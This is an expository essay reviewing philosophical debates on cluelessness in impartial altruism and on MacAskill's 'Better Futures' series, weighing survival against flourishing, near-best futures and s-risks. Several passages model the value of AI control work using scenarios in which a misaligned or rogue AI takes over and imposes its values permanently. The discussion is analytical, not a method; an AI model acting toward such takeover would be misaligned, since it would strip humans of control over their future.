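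It follows that we are not justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds. DiGiovanni calls such a preference a "c-preference" and says that impartial altruists should suspend judgment about which actions are better. Suspending judgment differs from believing that all actions are equally good, because that belief is itself a comparison.

The premises allow everyday judgements. In the sequence, he accepts intuitive comparisons when people understand in depth what determines the result and have succeeded consistently in similar cases. A nurse choosing a headache treatment may meet both conditions. Someone trying to improve the whole future meets neither, because nobody has observed a superintelligence or a civilisation spread across space, and altruists keep discovering considerations that reverse their plans. The second reason is weaker because nobody knows how often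 such reversals happen.

He also thinks that the considerations people have found are a biased sample. A taste for action could lead people to arguments for intervening, a fear of blame could lead them to arguments against it, and their interests, friends and reading also influence what they find. Suppose someone who campaigns for the welfare of digital minds learns that public sympathy for AI could make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over. To decide whether this should make them more pessimistic about the considerations still missing, and by how much, the campaigner would need to estimate how likely people were to discover this argument under each possible set of missing considerations, and nobody can do that with any confidence.

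### How AI safety work could have either sign

DiGiovanni applies the model to AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing serious damage even if they are misaligned. He divides the long-term future into four outcomes: a rogue AI imposes its values permanently, benevolent humans do, malevolent humans do, or something else happens. Suppose control work makes the rogue future 2 percentage points less likely. Of these, 1 point goes to benevolent humans, 0.1 to malevolent humans and 0.9 to everything else. If these futures are worth 0.7 (rogue), 2 (benevolent), −0.2 (malevolent) and 0 (everything else), the change in value is

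$$-0.02(0.7) + 0.01(2) + 0.001(-0.2) + 0.009(0) = +0.0058$$

If the benevolent humans' future is worth only 0.2, the total is −0.0122. He also varies what the work achieves.

| What varies | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a future under benevolent humans | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| Whether control work makes a rogue AI future less or more likely | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| Whether the probability taken from the rogue future goes to benevolent humans or mostly to everything else | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

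In the first case, the benevolent humans' future must be worth about 1.42, twice as much as the rogue AI's, for the work to do any good, because nearly half the probability goes to futures worth nothing. So one could be sure that benevolent humans would do better than a rogue AI and still not know whether control work helps. DiGiovanni distinguishes *outcome robustness* (achieving the aim would be good) from *implementation robustness* (the work would achieve the aim without side effects that outweigh the benefit).

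He says he chose the ranges arbitrarily, because we have no reason to choose narrower ones. The example therefore shows how the sign could be indeterminate, and anyone who can defend narrower ranges may be able to determine it. He also lets the values of the four futures vary independently, so a rogue AI's future can be worth 0.7 while one under benevolent humans is worth 0.2. If whatever made the human future disappointing would probably spoil the AI's as well, some of the worst combinations would be ruled out.

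Greaves and MacAskill doubt that a reasonable set of probabilities would include any on which spending $100 to reduce AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives in expectation. DiGiovanni thinks they greatly underestimate how badly such work could backfire. He admits that people's intuitions about how far to extrapolate from past surprises differ and are hard to spell out. The empirical premise therefore rests on a judgement about how wide the ranges should be, and it can't be confirmed from the numbers in the example.

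### Best guesses and effects that cancel out

The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, held a competition for critiques of the argument in 2026. EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) lists the entries selected for a week of discussion in August. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that 76 essays were entered, and that the judges withheld a prize of up to $50,000 for a decisive critique or an original solution because no entry had significantly changed their minds. But the judges were DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, whose ideas DiGiovanni's sequence draws on, so their decision is only weak evidence that the critiques fail.

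Critics had already argued that a best guess is still evidence. Good forecasters do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions, so perhaps our guesses about long-range actions do too. If we knew that we were right 51% of the time about whether a plan would help or harm, and that a plan did as much harm when we were wrong as good when we were right, then a plan that looks worth 10 units would be worth 0.2 units on average. That would be enough to prefer it to doing nothing.

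DiGiovanni agrees that the forecasting record is weak evidence in favour of our guesses. But we have to weigh it against the chance that our guesses track our biases, and against explicit models whose results could be positive or negative. If the guess could be anywhere from 45% to 60% reliable, the plan is worth between −1 and +2. We might guess how much weight to give the forecasting record, but then we would have to ask how reliable *that* guess was.

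A second reply is that the effects we are unaware of cancel out, because we have no idea whether they are good or bad. DiGiovanni answers that discovering a new consideration changes what we should think about those still missing, so we can no longer assume that the unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad. A commenter welcomes this, arguing that we could then adjust our estimates in the direction of the new information. DiGiovanni responds that we do have information, but it points in several directions and we have no clear way to combine it.

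We can still be right to assume symmetry now even if later discoveries will break it. Someone who gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads expects to abandon that figure as soon as it lands. DiGiovanni's answer works only because we have already found many considerations, each of which should have shifted our view of the rest by some unknown amount. If we had found none, the effects might cancel as they do for Lenman's bandit.

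Another group of critics would ignore unawareness for practical reasons. Crisford (2026) argues in *A case for ignoring unawareness* that if the argument is right, we seem to have no good reason to choose anything, so we may as well assume it is wrong. This wager works only if actions have zero value when the argument is right, but DiGiovanni holds that their value is then indeterminate. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an ordinary estimate of +2 for an action is correct, and a 50% chance that its value is indeterminate between −5 and +5. Its expected value then ranges from −1.5 to +3.5, so we cannot tell whether the action is good or bad. DiGiovanni also points out that we can still act on other values, such as honesty and compassion.

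Economists and philosophers have long argued that people who treat options as incomparable can be led into a sure loss. Someone who holds delay with a bonus of 1 may swap it for a rival plan worth 3, and then swap the rival plan for delay without the bonus. Each swap is permissible because the options are incomparable, but after both the person has lost 1. DiGiovanni replies that this argument assumes *decision-tree separability*, the principle that a choice should depend only on the options still ahead. A person who rejects the principle can remember giving up the bonus and refuse the second swap.

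### Where the boundary lies

In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, Buhler (2026) asks at what point we understand a decision too poorly to trust our best guess. Decisions range from treating a headache to choosing an AI policy for the benefit of the whole cosmos, and there is no obvious place to draw the line. The AI researcher Richard Ngo similarly observed that people are unaware of things and lack precise models even in fairly simple decisions, yet presumably they are not clueless about those decisions.

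DiGiovanni's criterion is that our understanding is too coarse when the verdict depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details of our model. He thinks our understanding of how to promote the impartial good is clearly too coarse, wherever the exact boundary lies. A vague boundary still allows clear cases, just as we can recognise a heap of sand without knowing the minimum number of grains. But applying the criterion requires judging which choices are arbitrary, which is part of what he and his critics disagree about. Buhler rejects only the most radical reading of the conclusion, because he thinks some comparisons are justified in at least a few contrived situations.

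A vague boundary is a bigger problem for the maximality rule. If *p* is between 0.61 and 0.95, delay is worth at least 0.25 and the rule ranks it above doing nothing. If we extend the range down to 0.59, the lowest value is −0.25 and the rule no longer ranks delay higher, although the range has barely changed. Magnus Vinding objects in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026) that the decision to include such an extreme probability can itself be arbitrary.

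Vinding prefers verdicts that come in degrees. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. When one option is doing nothing, with a fixed value of 0, the result is the midpoint of the other option's range divided by its half-width. For delay, the result falls from 1.06 to 0.94 when we extend the range of *p* to 0.59. Delay is still strongly favoured, which seems a more sensible response to such a small change.

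For the original range of 0.4 to 0.8, the midpoint is exactly zero. If we raise the lower limit to 0.45, the formula slightly favours delay, and if we reduce it to 0.35, it slightly favours doing nothing. A graded verdict is therefore informative when most of the range is on one side of zero, and much less so when the two sides are nearly balanced. In his comments in Aldred and Tremlett, Clifton considers the limits of our ranges so fuzzy that we may be unable to say even to what *degree* one action is better.

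### Tossing a coin between incomparable actions

The winning essay, *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (Thornley, 2026), argues that the conclusion fails even by DiGiovanni's own standards. Suppose we know so little about a claim that its probability could be less than 1% or more than 99%. We can bet on the claim, which saves 100 people if it is true, bet against it, which saves 100 people if it is false, or save one person for certain. Neither bet beats the certain option on every admissible probability, because each could save fewer than one person in expectation. But if we toss a fair coin to choose between the bets, we save 50 people in expectation whatever the probability is. The maximality rule therefore ranks tossing the coin above saving one person.

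The result generalises under standard mathematical conditions. If an action is not best on any admissible probability, some lottery over other actions has a higher expected value on all of them. So if there is any action that is never best, at least one impartial preference is justified, and the conclusion as DiGiovanni states it is false. And no alternative is justifiably preferable to an action that is uniquely best on at least one admissible probability. Thornley therefore recommends choosing such an action, for example by maximising expected value with whatever probabilities we would give if forced to name some. He says this takes us almost back to where we began.

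Actions that the result excludes are harder to find than Thornley first thought. He thought that donating exactly $5 to Make-A-Wish could not be the best action, because no amount of reflection would favour it over donating $4.99 and over donating $5.01. A commenter pointed out that it might tie with them, and Thornley agreed that the test failed. The question is instead whether reflection could rank a $5 donation at least joint first among *all* available actions, which he admits is much harder to answer.

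Clifton thinks the argument is neat but does not accept that being best on one probability is much reason to choose an action. He says that continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might be uniquely best on one admissible probability and terrible on another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause. Thornley's rule has a similar problem in the delay example. If campaigning against delay has exactly the opposite value of campaigning for it, supporting delay is best when *p* is 0.8 and opposing it is best when *p* is 0.4, so the rule permits both. The essay shows that some impartial comparisons are possible, but it doesn't settle which side to take on the pace of AI.

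### Rejecting the normative premise

Some critics think that DiGiovanni demands too much before we can prefer an action on impartial grounds. One of them, the philosopher Richard Chappell, thinks some actions are so obviously better than others that we should reject any argument to the contrary. DiGiovanni answers that we cannot directly perceive which action has better total consequences, as we might perceive that cruelty is wrong. We have to weigh the consequences, and there are too many for intuition to be reliable. This answer is persuasive for a claim such as "AI control work improves the cosmos", but less so for a choice between two versions of a plan that are identical except that one causes an obvious harm.

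Others think the premise is unmotivated because it presupposes one account of impartiality. Impartiality might only require giving everyone's interests equal weight when considering the effects we can assess, rather than every effect in the universe. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* observes that the premise requires the verdict of a better-informed evaluator, and seems to let us reach it indirectly. DiGiovanni accepts indirect evidence in principle, but wants a reason to think it tracks total consequences.

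The more constructive critics start from our reasons for acting rather than from total welfare. In *The Cluelessness Horizon Argument*, Kokko (2026) argues that consequences we know nothing about, like events outside our control, cannot give us reasons to choose one action over another, so we should base our decisions on the effects we can assess. We would still care equally about people beyond the horizon of what we can assess, but would have no way to take them into account.

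DiGiovanni objects that we can divide up the effects in different ways. If we say that a malaria donation definitely saves lives and that we are clueless about the rest, the donation looks good. It looks bad if we instead say that it makes one particular future with a vast number of happy people less likely, and that we are clueless about everything else. Kokko replies that nobody can give the effect on that future a usable probability, so it belongs beyond the horizon. This reply deals with the example, but it relies on a boundary between estimates we can trust and those we cannot, and Buhler finds that boundary unclear.

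*Bracketing* turns this idea into a decision rule. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two versions. In *bottom-up* bracketing, we set aside each person for whom it is indeterminate which option is better, and add up the interests of the rest. In *top-down* bracketing, we use the largest groups for which the comparison is determinate. Suppose option B is better than option A by 1 for Ann. A is better by 15 for one of Ben and Cat and worse by 5 for the other, but we have no idea who would benefit. Bottom-up bracketing sets Ben and Cat aside and chooses B because it is better for Ann. Top-down bracketing considers all three together and chooses A, which is better by 15 − 5 − 1 = 9 in total whether Ben or Cat benefits.

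So bottom-up bracketing can recommend an option that is certain to have worse total consequences, and Kollin and colleagues reject it partly for that reason. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (2026), whose pseudonymous author shared second prize with Vinding, defends it by arguing that altruistic reasons come from individuals. Ann has a complaint if we choose A, but neither Ben nor Cat has a clear complaint if we choose B. DiGiovanni comments in Aldred and Tremlett that the essay moved him towards bottom-up bracketing. But he doubts that it will guide many real choices, because a malaria donation also seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and we do not know how the benefits and harms compare. Mogensen adds that the verdict may depend on how we identify people who do not exist yet.

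Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours helping people in the near term, but it is less clear that this rules out work on AI. If an intelligence explosion could, within a few years, kill many of the people who receive bed nets, a donor who cares only about them still has to consider it. Both versions of bracketing can also rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Part of the paper's response is a way to extend bracketing to a series of choices so that nobody can exploit the circle.

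### What follows in practice

DiGiovanni's argument applies to impartial altruism and other very far-reaching values, so he does not conclude that nothing matters. People can still act on honesty, compassion or loyalty to those they love. For example, engineers who had promised to test an AI model before releasing it could refuse to release it untested because breaking the promise would be dishonest, but they could not also claim that the effects on trillions of future lives favour their decision.

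What people who reject the argument should do depends on where they think it fails. Those who reject the normative premise because they would set aside effects they cannot assess should probably prioritize near-term causes. Those who would trust a best guess about all the consequences should include even the strangest considerations in it. Those who think the empirical premise does not apply to some cautious options, such as saving money until they know more, should choose those options over more popular projects to which it does apply.

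The third group might hope to exempt the search for crucial considerations from this argument. In the delay example, suppose a search that used no time or resources would reveal for certain whether people would use the extra time well. The planner would go ahead with the delay if they would and cancel it if not, for an expected value of 10*p*, or between 4 and 8. This is better than doing nothing at every admissible probability, and better than delaying without searching by 15(1 − *p*), which is at least 3. The maximality rule therefore recommends the search, even though it does not determine whether delay itself is good.

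DiGiovanni doubts that real searches are free of side effects. Research changes which ideas come to mind later, so it may lead someone to attempt a worse plan than they otherwise would have. Saving may inspire others to save money they would have spent on something urgent and valuable. If side effects could be worth anything from −10 to +10, the search is worth between −6 and +18, so the planner is again clueless about whether to search.

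DiGiovanni adds that even a search without side effects may not help if it only finds a safe alternative. Suppose someone who does nothing now will later take an action worth between −5 and +5, while someone who thinks first will find an action worth exactly +1. Thinking first is not better under every admissible probability, because the default action might have been worth +5. The clean search avoids this problem because it keeps the original plan available and establishes whether that plan is good. Most research on crucial considerations produces new arguments without settling the question, so it is unclear whether it would pass DiGiovanni's test.

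*Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, another response to the argument, asks why learning should fail here when it works in much the same way in so many other fields. On DiGiovanni's view, it fails because its side effects could be as large as its benefits. That is much harder to believe of a private investigation than of a public campaign. A modest limit on the side effects would be enough to restore the case for searching. If their harm could not exceed 3, the clean search would still be better than doing nothing. I know of no proof of such a limit, but DiGiovanni has also not shown that the side effects of small, careful investigations are large enough to matter.

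Capacity building fares worse under the argument because it works by influencing other people. Building a movement or gaining influence over AI development is meant to give people with good values more power. But DiGiovanni thinks our ideas of both power and good values are too coarse for us to know whether a given step increases them, or what else it changes. For instance, helping the United States win an AI race might strengthen liberal democracy but also make a misaligned AI more likely. A commenter on the restatement remained sceptical that such dangers outweigh the intuitive benefits of promoting wisdom and cooperation. Under the maximality rule, though, the dangers need to outweigh the benefits on only one admissible probability.

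A project can look good under every admissible probability assignment until we count its effect on other people's plans. Suppose a project is worth +2 but draws a colleague away from a campaign worth between −5 and +5. Together, the two effects are worth between −3 and +7, so the project is no longer clearly better than doing nothing.

When a reader asked whether humans would always be clueless, DiGiovanni answered that we probably can't compare any two actions now, but that much more evidence and better models might one day let us compare some. On impartial grounds, he can recommend gathering that evidence only if the research itself passes his test, though he can recommend it for other reasons. He thinks intellectual honesty requires being clear about why we act. Someone who works on AI risk only because nobody has suggested anything better should admit it, which will make it easier to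 change course when somebody does.

He also proposes a study that would be useful to people who reject his conclusion. Researchers could compare forecasting methods across fields where people have discovered crucial considerations at different rates, and see which methods stay most accurate as discoveries become more frequent. If some methods stayed accurate even in the fields with the most discoveries, planners would have more reason to use them to forecast an intelligence explosion.

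## How the value of surviving futures changes priorities

Altruists who want to compare long-range actions despite the argument from cluelessness need a simpler goal than maximising total value over the whole future. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, *maxipok*, which is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe. A planner who follows maxipok judges a treaty or a slowdown in AI development by how much it reduces the chance of such a catastrophe.

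The rule works well if all the futures in which humanity survives are roughly alike in value, because reaching any of them would then secure nearly everything at stake. It also works if surviving futures differ enormously but nobody today can influence which one comes about. MacAskill rejects both assumptions in Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays from August 2025. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI.)

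### Survival multiplied by flourishing

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, separates two ways to improve the future. *Surviving*, *S*, is the probability that humanity avoids extinction, permanent disempowerment and similar catastrophes this century. *Flourishing*, *F*, is how good the future will be on average if humanity does avoid them, as a share of the best feasible future. A future after such a catastrophe is worth roughly zero, so the expected value of the future is

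$$V = S \times F$$

MacAskill's illustrative figures, which are close to his own views, are 80% for survival and 10% for flourishing, so *V*, their product, is 8%. Removing all risk to survival would raise *V* to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would have the same effect. Raising flourishing to 100% would raise *V* to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times the gain from removing all risk to survival.

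The comparison changes if surviving futures are already good.

| Survival | Flourishing | Expected value | Gain from removing all risk to survival | Gain from making surviving futures as good as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 8% | 2 points | 72 points |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 16 points | 16 points |
| 80% | 95% | 76% | 19 points | 4 points |

If flourishing is at 80%, the two problems are equally large, and at higher levels survival is the larger problem. Whether maxipok is a good guide therefore depends heavily on how good surviving futures are likely to be.

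Following maxipok can also do harm. Suppose that putting one government in charge of all advanced AI would raise the chance of survival from 80% to 90% but lower flourishing by 2 percentage points, because a few officials' values would shape everything. Under maxipok, the plan should be adopted whatever the starting level of flourishing. If flourishing falls from 80% to 78%, *V* rises from 64% to about 70%, so adopting the plan is right. If flourishing falls from 10% to 8%, *V* drops from 8% to 7.2%, so the plan makes the future worse.

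The formula also assumes that the worlds people save are as promising as the average one. *Supplement* (MacAskill, 2026), a companion to the series, gives a counterexample. In it, the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and flourishing at 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and flourishing at 1%. The average risk is 20% and average flourishing is 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, because most catastrophes occur in badly run worlds. The saved future is then worth 1.9% on average, about a fifth of what the formula suggests.

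MacAskill acknowledges that the future after avoiding takeover could instead be more valuable in scenarios where takeover is more likely. If AI algorithms can become vastly more efficient, takeover is more likely, but each computer could also support more value if people avoid takeover. He thinks the first effect is probably stronger but considers this debatable.

### How one error could forfeit most of the value

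Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that flourishing is low because only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best feasible one. They define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A *eutopia*, or near-best future, has at least 90% of the best feasible future's value, and a *mostly-great* future has at least 50%.

The series defines these percentages using gambles. A future is worth 10% if a guarantee of it is as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. This makes the series' claim harder to accept than it first sounds. The test case is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, with great freedom, no war and very little suffering, even among animals and digital minds. If it is worth less than 50%, a coin toss between extinction and the best feasible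 future is better than a guarantee of this utopia. A footnote adds that someone could consider the gamble better and still think it wrong to choose it, for instance because it imposes a large risk on other people.

Moorhouse and MacAskill begin by noting that most societies since the invention of farming have permitted slavery, the subjugation of women or other grave wrongs, and that many of their members saw nothing wrong. People with many different moral views also regard the present as a catastrophe, though for different reasons. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, and cosmopolitans point to the millions of children who die from preventable diseases.

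A rich and peaceful future could contain errors just as large. If people own digital minds as they own software, they may treat vast numbers of beings far worse than they should. If they give digital minds full voting rights, the fast-growing digital population may soon outvote humans, which would be a disaster if human values matter in a special way. A civilisation might also fill space with "happiness machines" that feel constant bliss but have no friendships, knowledge or autonomy. This could be close to ideal if only experience matters, but it could lose nearly all the value the future could have had if those other goods matter too. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that there is often no safe option that would be excellent on most reasonable moral views, and they do not say which views are right.

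If the value of the future is a *product* of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, doing badly on just one of them can eliminate most of its value. Suppose there are five factors, each scored from 0 to 1. A future that scores 0.9 on four of them and 0.1 on the fifth has an average score of 0.74, but a product of only 0.07.

In Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model, each factor is independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future scores about 0.03, and three-quarters of futures score below 0.034. The best future in a thousand scores about 0.48, which is about 15 times the average.

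This result depends much more on multiplying the factors than on their independence. The factors may be correlated, because a society wise enough to answer one question well may answer the others well too. But even if all five factors always had the same score, the average future would be worth only about a sixth of the best. If the value of the future were the average of the factors instead of their product, a typical future would be worth at least half of the best.

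Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplication by comparing the future to a person whose life is going well in every respect except for severe depression. Such a person may be no better off overall than someone with an ordinary life. The comparison works best for failings that, like depression, spoil everything else. It is less clear that a lack of diversity would greatly reduce the value of everything else, since people in such a society could still enjoy their happiness and freedom.

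### How value grows with resources

How rare near-best futures are also depends on whether value keeps growing as a civilisation uses more resources. On a *linear* view, twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. Around 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value, assuming nobody used the other galaxies very well.

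On a linear view, people would also have to use those resources in almost exactly the right way. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses to produce far more value than nearly all the others. They cite a preliminary survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, though this is slim evidence about what very different minds could experience. Their better argument is that we don't know how much better the best uses are, and even a modest chance that they are enormously better raises their expected value far above that of ordinary uses.

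Linear views also rank a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, above a guaranteed common-sense utopia confined to our solar system. Many people find this absurd. A *bounded* view avoids it by putting a ceiling on value. A civilisation might then get close to the ceiling with a small share of the available resources, and near-best futures could be common.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most bounded views don't have this result. The ceiling might apply to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains a vast number of other civilisations. Humanity could then change the total only slightly, and any smooth curve looks almost straight over a short enough stretch. Such a view therefore has nearly the same practical implications as a linear one.

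The ceiling might instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. The result then depends on how the view combines good and bad. Let *g* be the amount of good in a future and *b* the amount of bad, and let *v* be a function that levels off. A view can combine them separately or jointly:

$$\text{separately: } v(g) + v(-b) \qquad\qquad \text{jointly: } v(g-b)$$

For example, let *v*(*x*) be *x*/(1 + *x*) for goods and its mirror image for bads, and let one unit of good be a common-sense utopia around a single star. That utopia is then worth 0.5. Suppose a civilisation fills 10²² star systems, and all are utopias except one, which contains a unit of bad. If the view counts good and bad separately, the goods are worth almost 1 and the bad system subtracts 0.5. The total is just under 0.5, so this future narrowly fails to be mostly great. *No Easy Eutopia* reaches the same figure of one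 bad resource in 10²². If the view counts good and bad jointly, the future is worth almost 1 despite the bad system.

Joint views make near-best futures fairly easy to reach, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find them implausible because they think a tiny change in the balance of good and bad should not make so much difference. On these views, a future in which a million galaxies of bad exactly offset an equal amount of good is worth nothing, and adding a utopia around one star makes it excellent. But the same intuition counts against the separate view, on which one bad star system among 10²² cancels half the value of all the good ones. The objection therefore does not favour the separate view, which makes near-best futures rare.

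Someone unsure which of these views is right could average them. Suppose they think a linear view and two bounded views are equally likely, and common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the linear view and 0.8 on each bounded view. The average is 0.53, so common-sense utopia narrowly counts as mostly great. But this method assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that someone who used it in the 1920s, when cosmologists found that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought, would have had to cut the linear view's influence to less than a billionth of what it had been. They prefer methods that give the linear view more influence, which make near-best futures rare again. They draw no strong conclusion, because philosophers have no settled way to compare the stakes across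 moral theories.

### Whether later generations would find the target

Even a narrow target can be easy to hit if people aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aeroplanes are common because engineers try to build them. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether later generations might aim for near-best futures in the same way.

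People with very different values agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. But health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so we can infer little from this agreement about what people would do once they had plenty of both. Someone who values bliss and someone who values satisfied preferences can both support a hospital today, though with advanced technology they might build entirely different societies. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, whichever way they go, but may be far apart after 100 miles.

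Moral progress since the abolition of slavery also offers some hope, but much of it happened because mistreated groups protested and organised. Farmed chickens cannot do that, and people could design digital minds that never complain.

Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and find arguments that no human has thought of. But this would help only people who wanted to discover what is best and were willing to act on the answer. Very wealthy people might give more because they run out of selfish uses for money. But billionaires currently give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return.

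Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument against convergence applies whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, the truth may be so strange or demanding that people who learn it do not want to act on it. If there are none, people who start from different values and reflect in different ways have little reason to arrive at the same detailed view. Agreement on general principles would not be enough either, because two people who both want to maximize happiness could still disagree about which kinds of mind and experience produce the most.

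They are more hopeful about trade between people who disagree. If most people want a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and a minority wants to create as much wellbeing as possible in all the other galaxies, both groups can get nearly everything they want. This works less well when each group wants as many resources as possible for a different purpose. It also fails if a small group seizes power and nobody in it holds the right values.

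These arguments raised MacAskill's estimate of the expected value of a surviving future from less than 1% of what it could be to 5–10%. Flourishing would still be the larger problem on a more optimistic estimate. Suppose there is a 30% chance that later generations converge on the best feasible future, and that the future is otherwise worth 5% as much. The expected value of a surviving future is then about 34% of the best feasible. If the chance of survival is 80%, completely solving the flourishing problem would add about eight times as much expected value as removing all risk to survival. The two problems would be equally large only if the chance of convergence were about 79%.

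### Whether anyone can improve the odds

How much an extra year of work on a problem achieves depends on more than the problem's size. MacAskill considers this the strongest objection to his view, so he claims only that flourishing and survival are of comparable priority. With his illustrative figures, raising survival by one percentage point adds 0.1 points to *V*, and raising flourishing by one point adds 0.8. Work on survival is therefore better if the same effort would raise survival by more than eight times as many points as it would raise flourishing.

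A company can invest in alignment research and a foundation can stockpile protective equipment without anyone else's agreement, but rules for digital minds or distant galaxies would probably need governments to cooperate. Some of these questions will arise only late in an intelligence explosion, when early work may have become irrelevant and much more capable AI will be available to help. The work may also take too long. MacAskill notes that it looks better if AGI is at least three years away, which is far from certain if Amodei is right that AI may soon be able to build its own successor.

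The supplement to Forethought's *Better Futures* replies that AI takeover also seemed intractable a decade ago, when hardly any organisations worked on it. Researchers made progress by studying smaller versions of the problem in existing systems. People could do the same for flourishing by deciding which values to give current AI models, or by settling who may mine asteroids before anyone has to divide up the stars. The comparison is encouraging, but AI safety is only one case, and researchers had years to develop it before AI became very capable.

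According to the same supplement, work on flourishing is perhaps 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival but also 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two factors roughly cancel. MacAskill also thinks flourishing is a problem about 100 times as large. Taken literally, these figures would make work on flourishing about 100 times as valuable as work on survival, which is a much stronger claim than that the two deserve comparable priority. The figures are rough guesses, and he is least sure of the one for tractability.

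Forethought itself raises a further objection. Suppose a campaigner thinks a city bill has an even chance of passing. If the councillors are undecided, lobbying them could tip the vote. If they will all follow the mayor, who has already made a decision the campaigner doesn't know, the odds may still look even to the campaigner, but lobbying the councillors is nearly useless. *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) applies this distinction to the probability *p* that a surviving civilisation reaches a mostly-great future.

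The model assumes that a given effort always shifts the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same small amount, α. The effort then raises *p* by α*p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is 50%. Someone who is unsure what *p* is, and whose average estimate is *p̄*, should expect a gain of

$$\alpha\,\big[\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p) - \mathrm{Var}(p)\,\big]$$

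where Var(*p*) is the variance of their estimate. If *p* is definitely 10%, the bracket equals 0.09. If there is a 90% chance that *p* is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 91%, the average is still 10%, but the bracket is only 0.017. The same effort achieves less than a fifth as much, because success is probably either almost impossible or almost assured.

Under Forethought's best guess about the range of possibilities, this uncertainty reduces the expected effect of work on flourishing by about 60%. It reduces the expected effect of work on survival by less, because people know more about survival. Close calls with nuclear weapons, for instance, are strong evidence that survival was never guaranteed. Overall, accounting for this uncertainty makes work on survival look about twice as promising relative to work on flourishing.

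The model's gap between the two problems also shrinks if we treat flourishing of 10% as a one-in-ten chance of the best feasible future, and assume that a given effort shifts the log-odds of either survival or flourishing by the same amount. Work on flourishing is then 4.5 times as valuable as work on survival, rather than 36 times, because a probability of 80% is easier to raise by a percentage point than one of 10%. Halving this for the extra uncertainty leaves a little over two. If flourishing is also somewhat harder to influence, the two kinds of work are about equally valuable, which supports MacAskill's cautious conclusion better than the 36-fold figure does.

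People who think survival is unlikely have another reason to hesitate to work on flourishing. *Focusing on Flourishing Even When Survival is Unlikely* points out that if current policies would probably lead to extinction, humanity will probably survive only if something disrupts them. The same disruption could undo earlier work on flourishing, such as a law on digital minds that depended on the old institutions.

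### Futures worse than extinction

All these calculations assume that the average surviving future is better than extinction. If it is worse, flourishing is negative and maxipok is the wrong rule to follow. With survival at 80% and flourishing at −10%, *V* is −8%, and removing all risk to survival would lower *V* to −10%.

The average value of surviving futures can be negative even if nearly all of them are good. Suppose 95% of them are worth 20% of the best feasible future, and the other 5% contain so much suffering that they are worth −500%. The average is 19 − 25 = −6%. Reducing the share of terrible futures from 5% to 2%, with the rest still worth 20%, would raise the average to 9.6%, and improving the chance of survival would be worthwhile again.

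Writers call the danger of suffering on such an enormous scale an *s-risk*. MacAskill says that preventing s-risks might be the top priority, depending on one's values and how much anyone can do to reduce the risks, but his series focuses on making good futures better. *No Easy Eutopia*'s toy model leaves out terrible futures because it multiplies numbers between 0 and 1, which can't give a negative value. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls this a major mistake, since it is not hard to imagine how we could produce a future of negative value.

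Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that threats made in bargaining could produce such a future even if nobody values suffering for its own sake. Someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless a person who does care hands over some resources. If that person refuses and the threat is carried out, the animals suffer, although neither side wanted that result. If a unit of resources spent on suffering does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent on happiness does good, then a future that devotes 99% of its resources to happiness and 1% to carrying out such threats is slightly worse than extinction. The freedom to bargain that makes a near-best future more likely could therefore also produce a terrible one, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is worth trying hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires some sacrifice.

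The weight given to suffering can also reverse the choice between a safe strategy and an ambitious one. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safe option, with a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance each of eutopia and extinction, to an ambitious option, with a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Averaging the three moral views above, on the assumption that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same under each, makes the ambitious option far worse than extinction, because one of the bounded views puts no limit on how bad a dystopia can be. The ambitious option is much better than the safe one if the views are instead compared in pairs.

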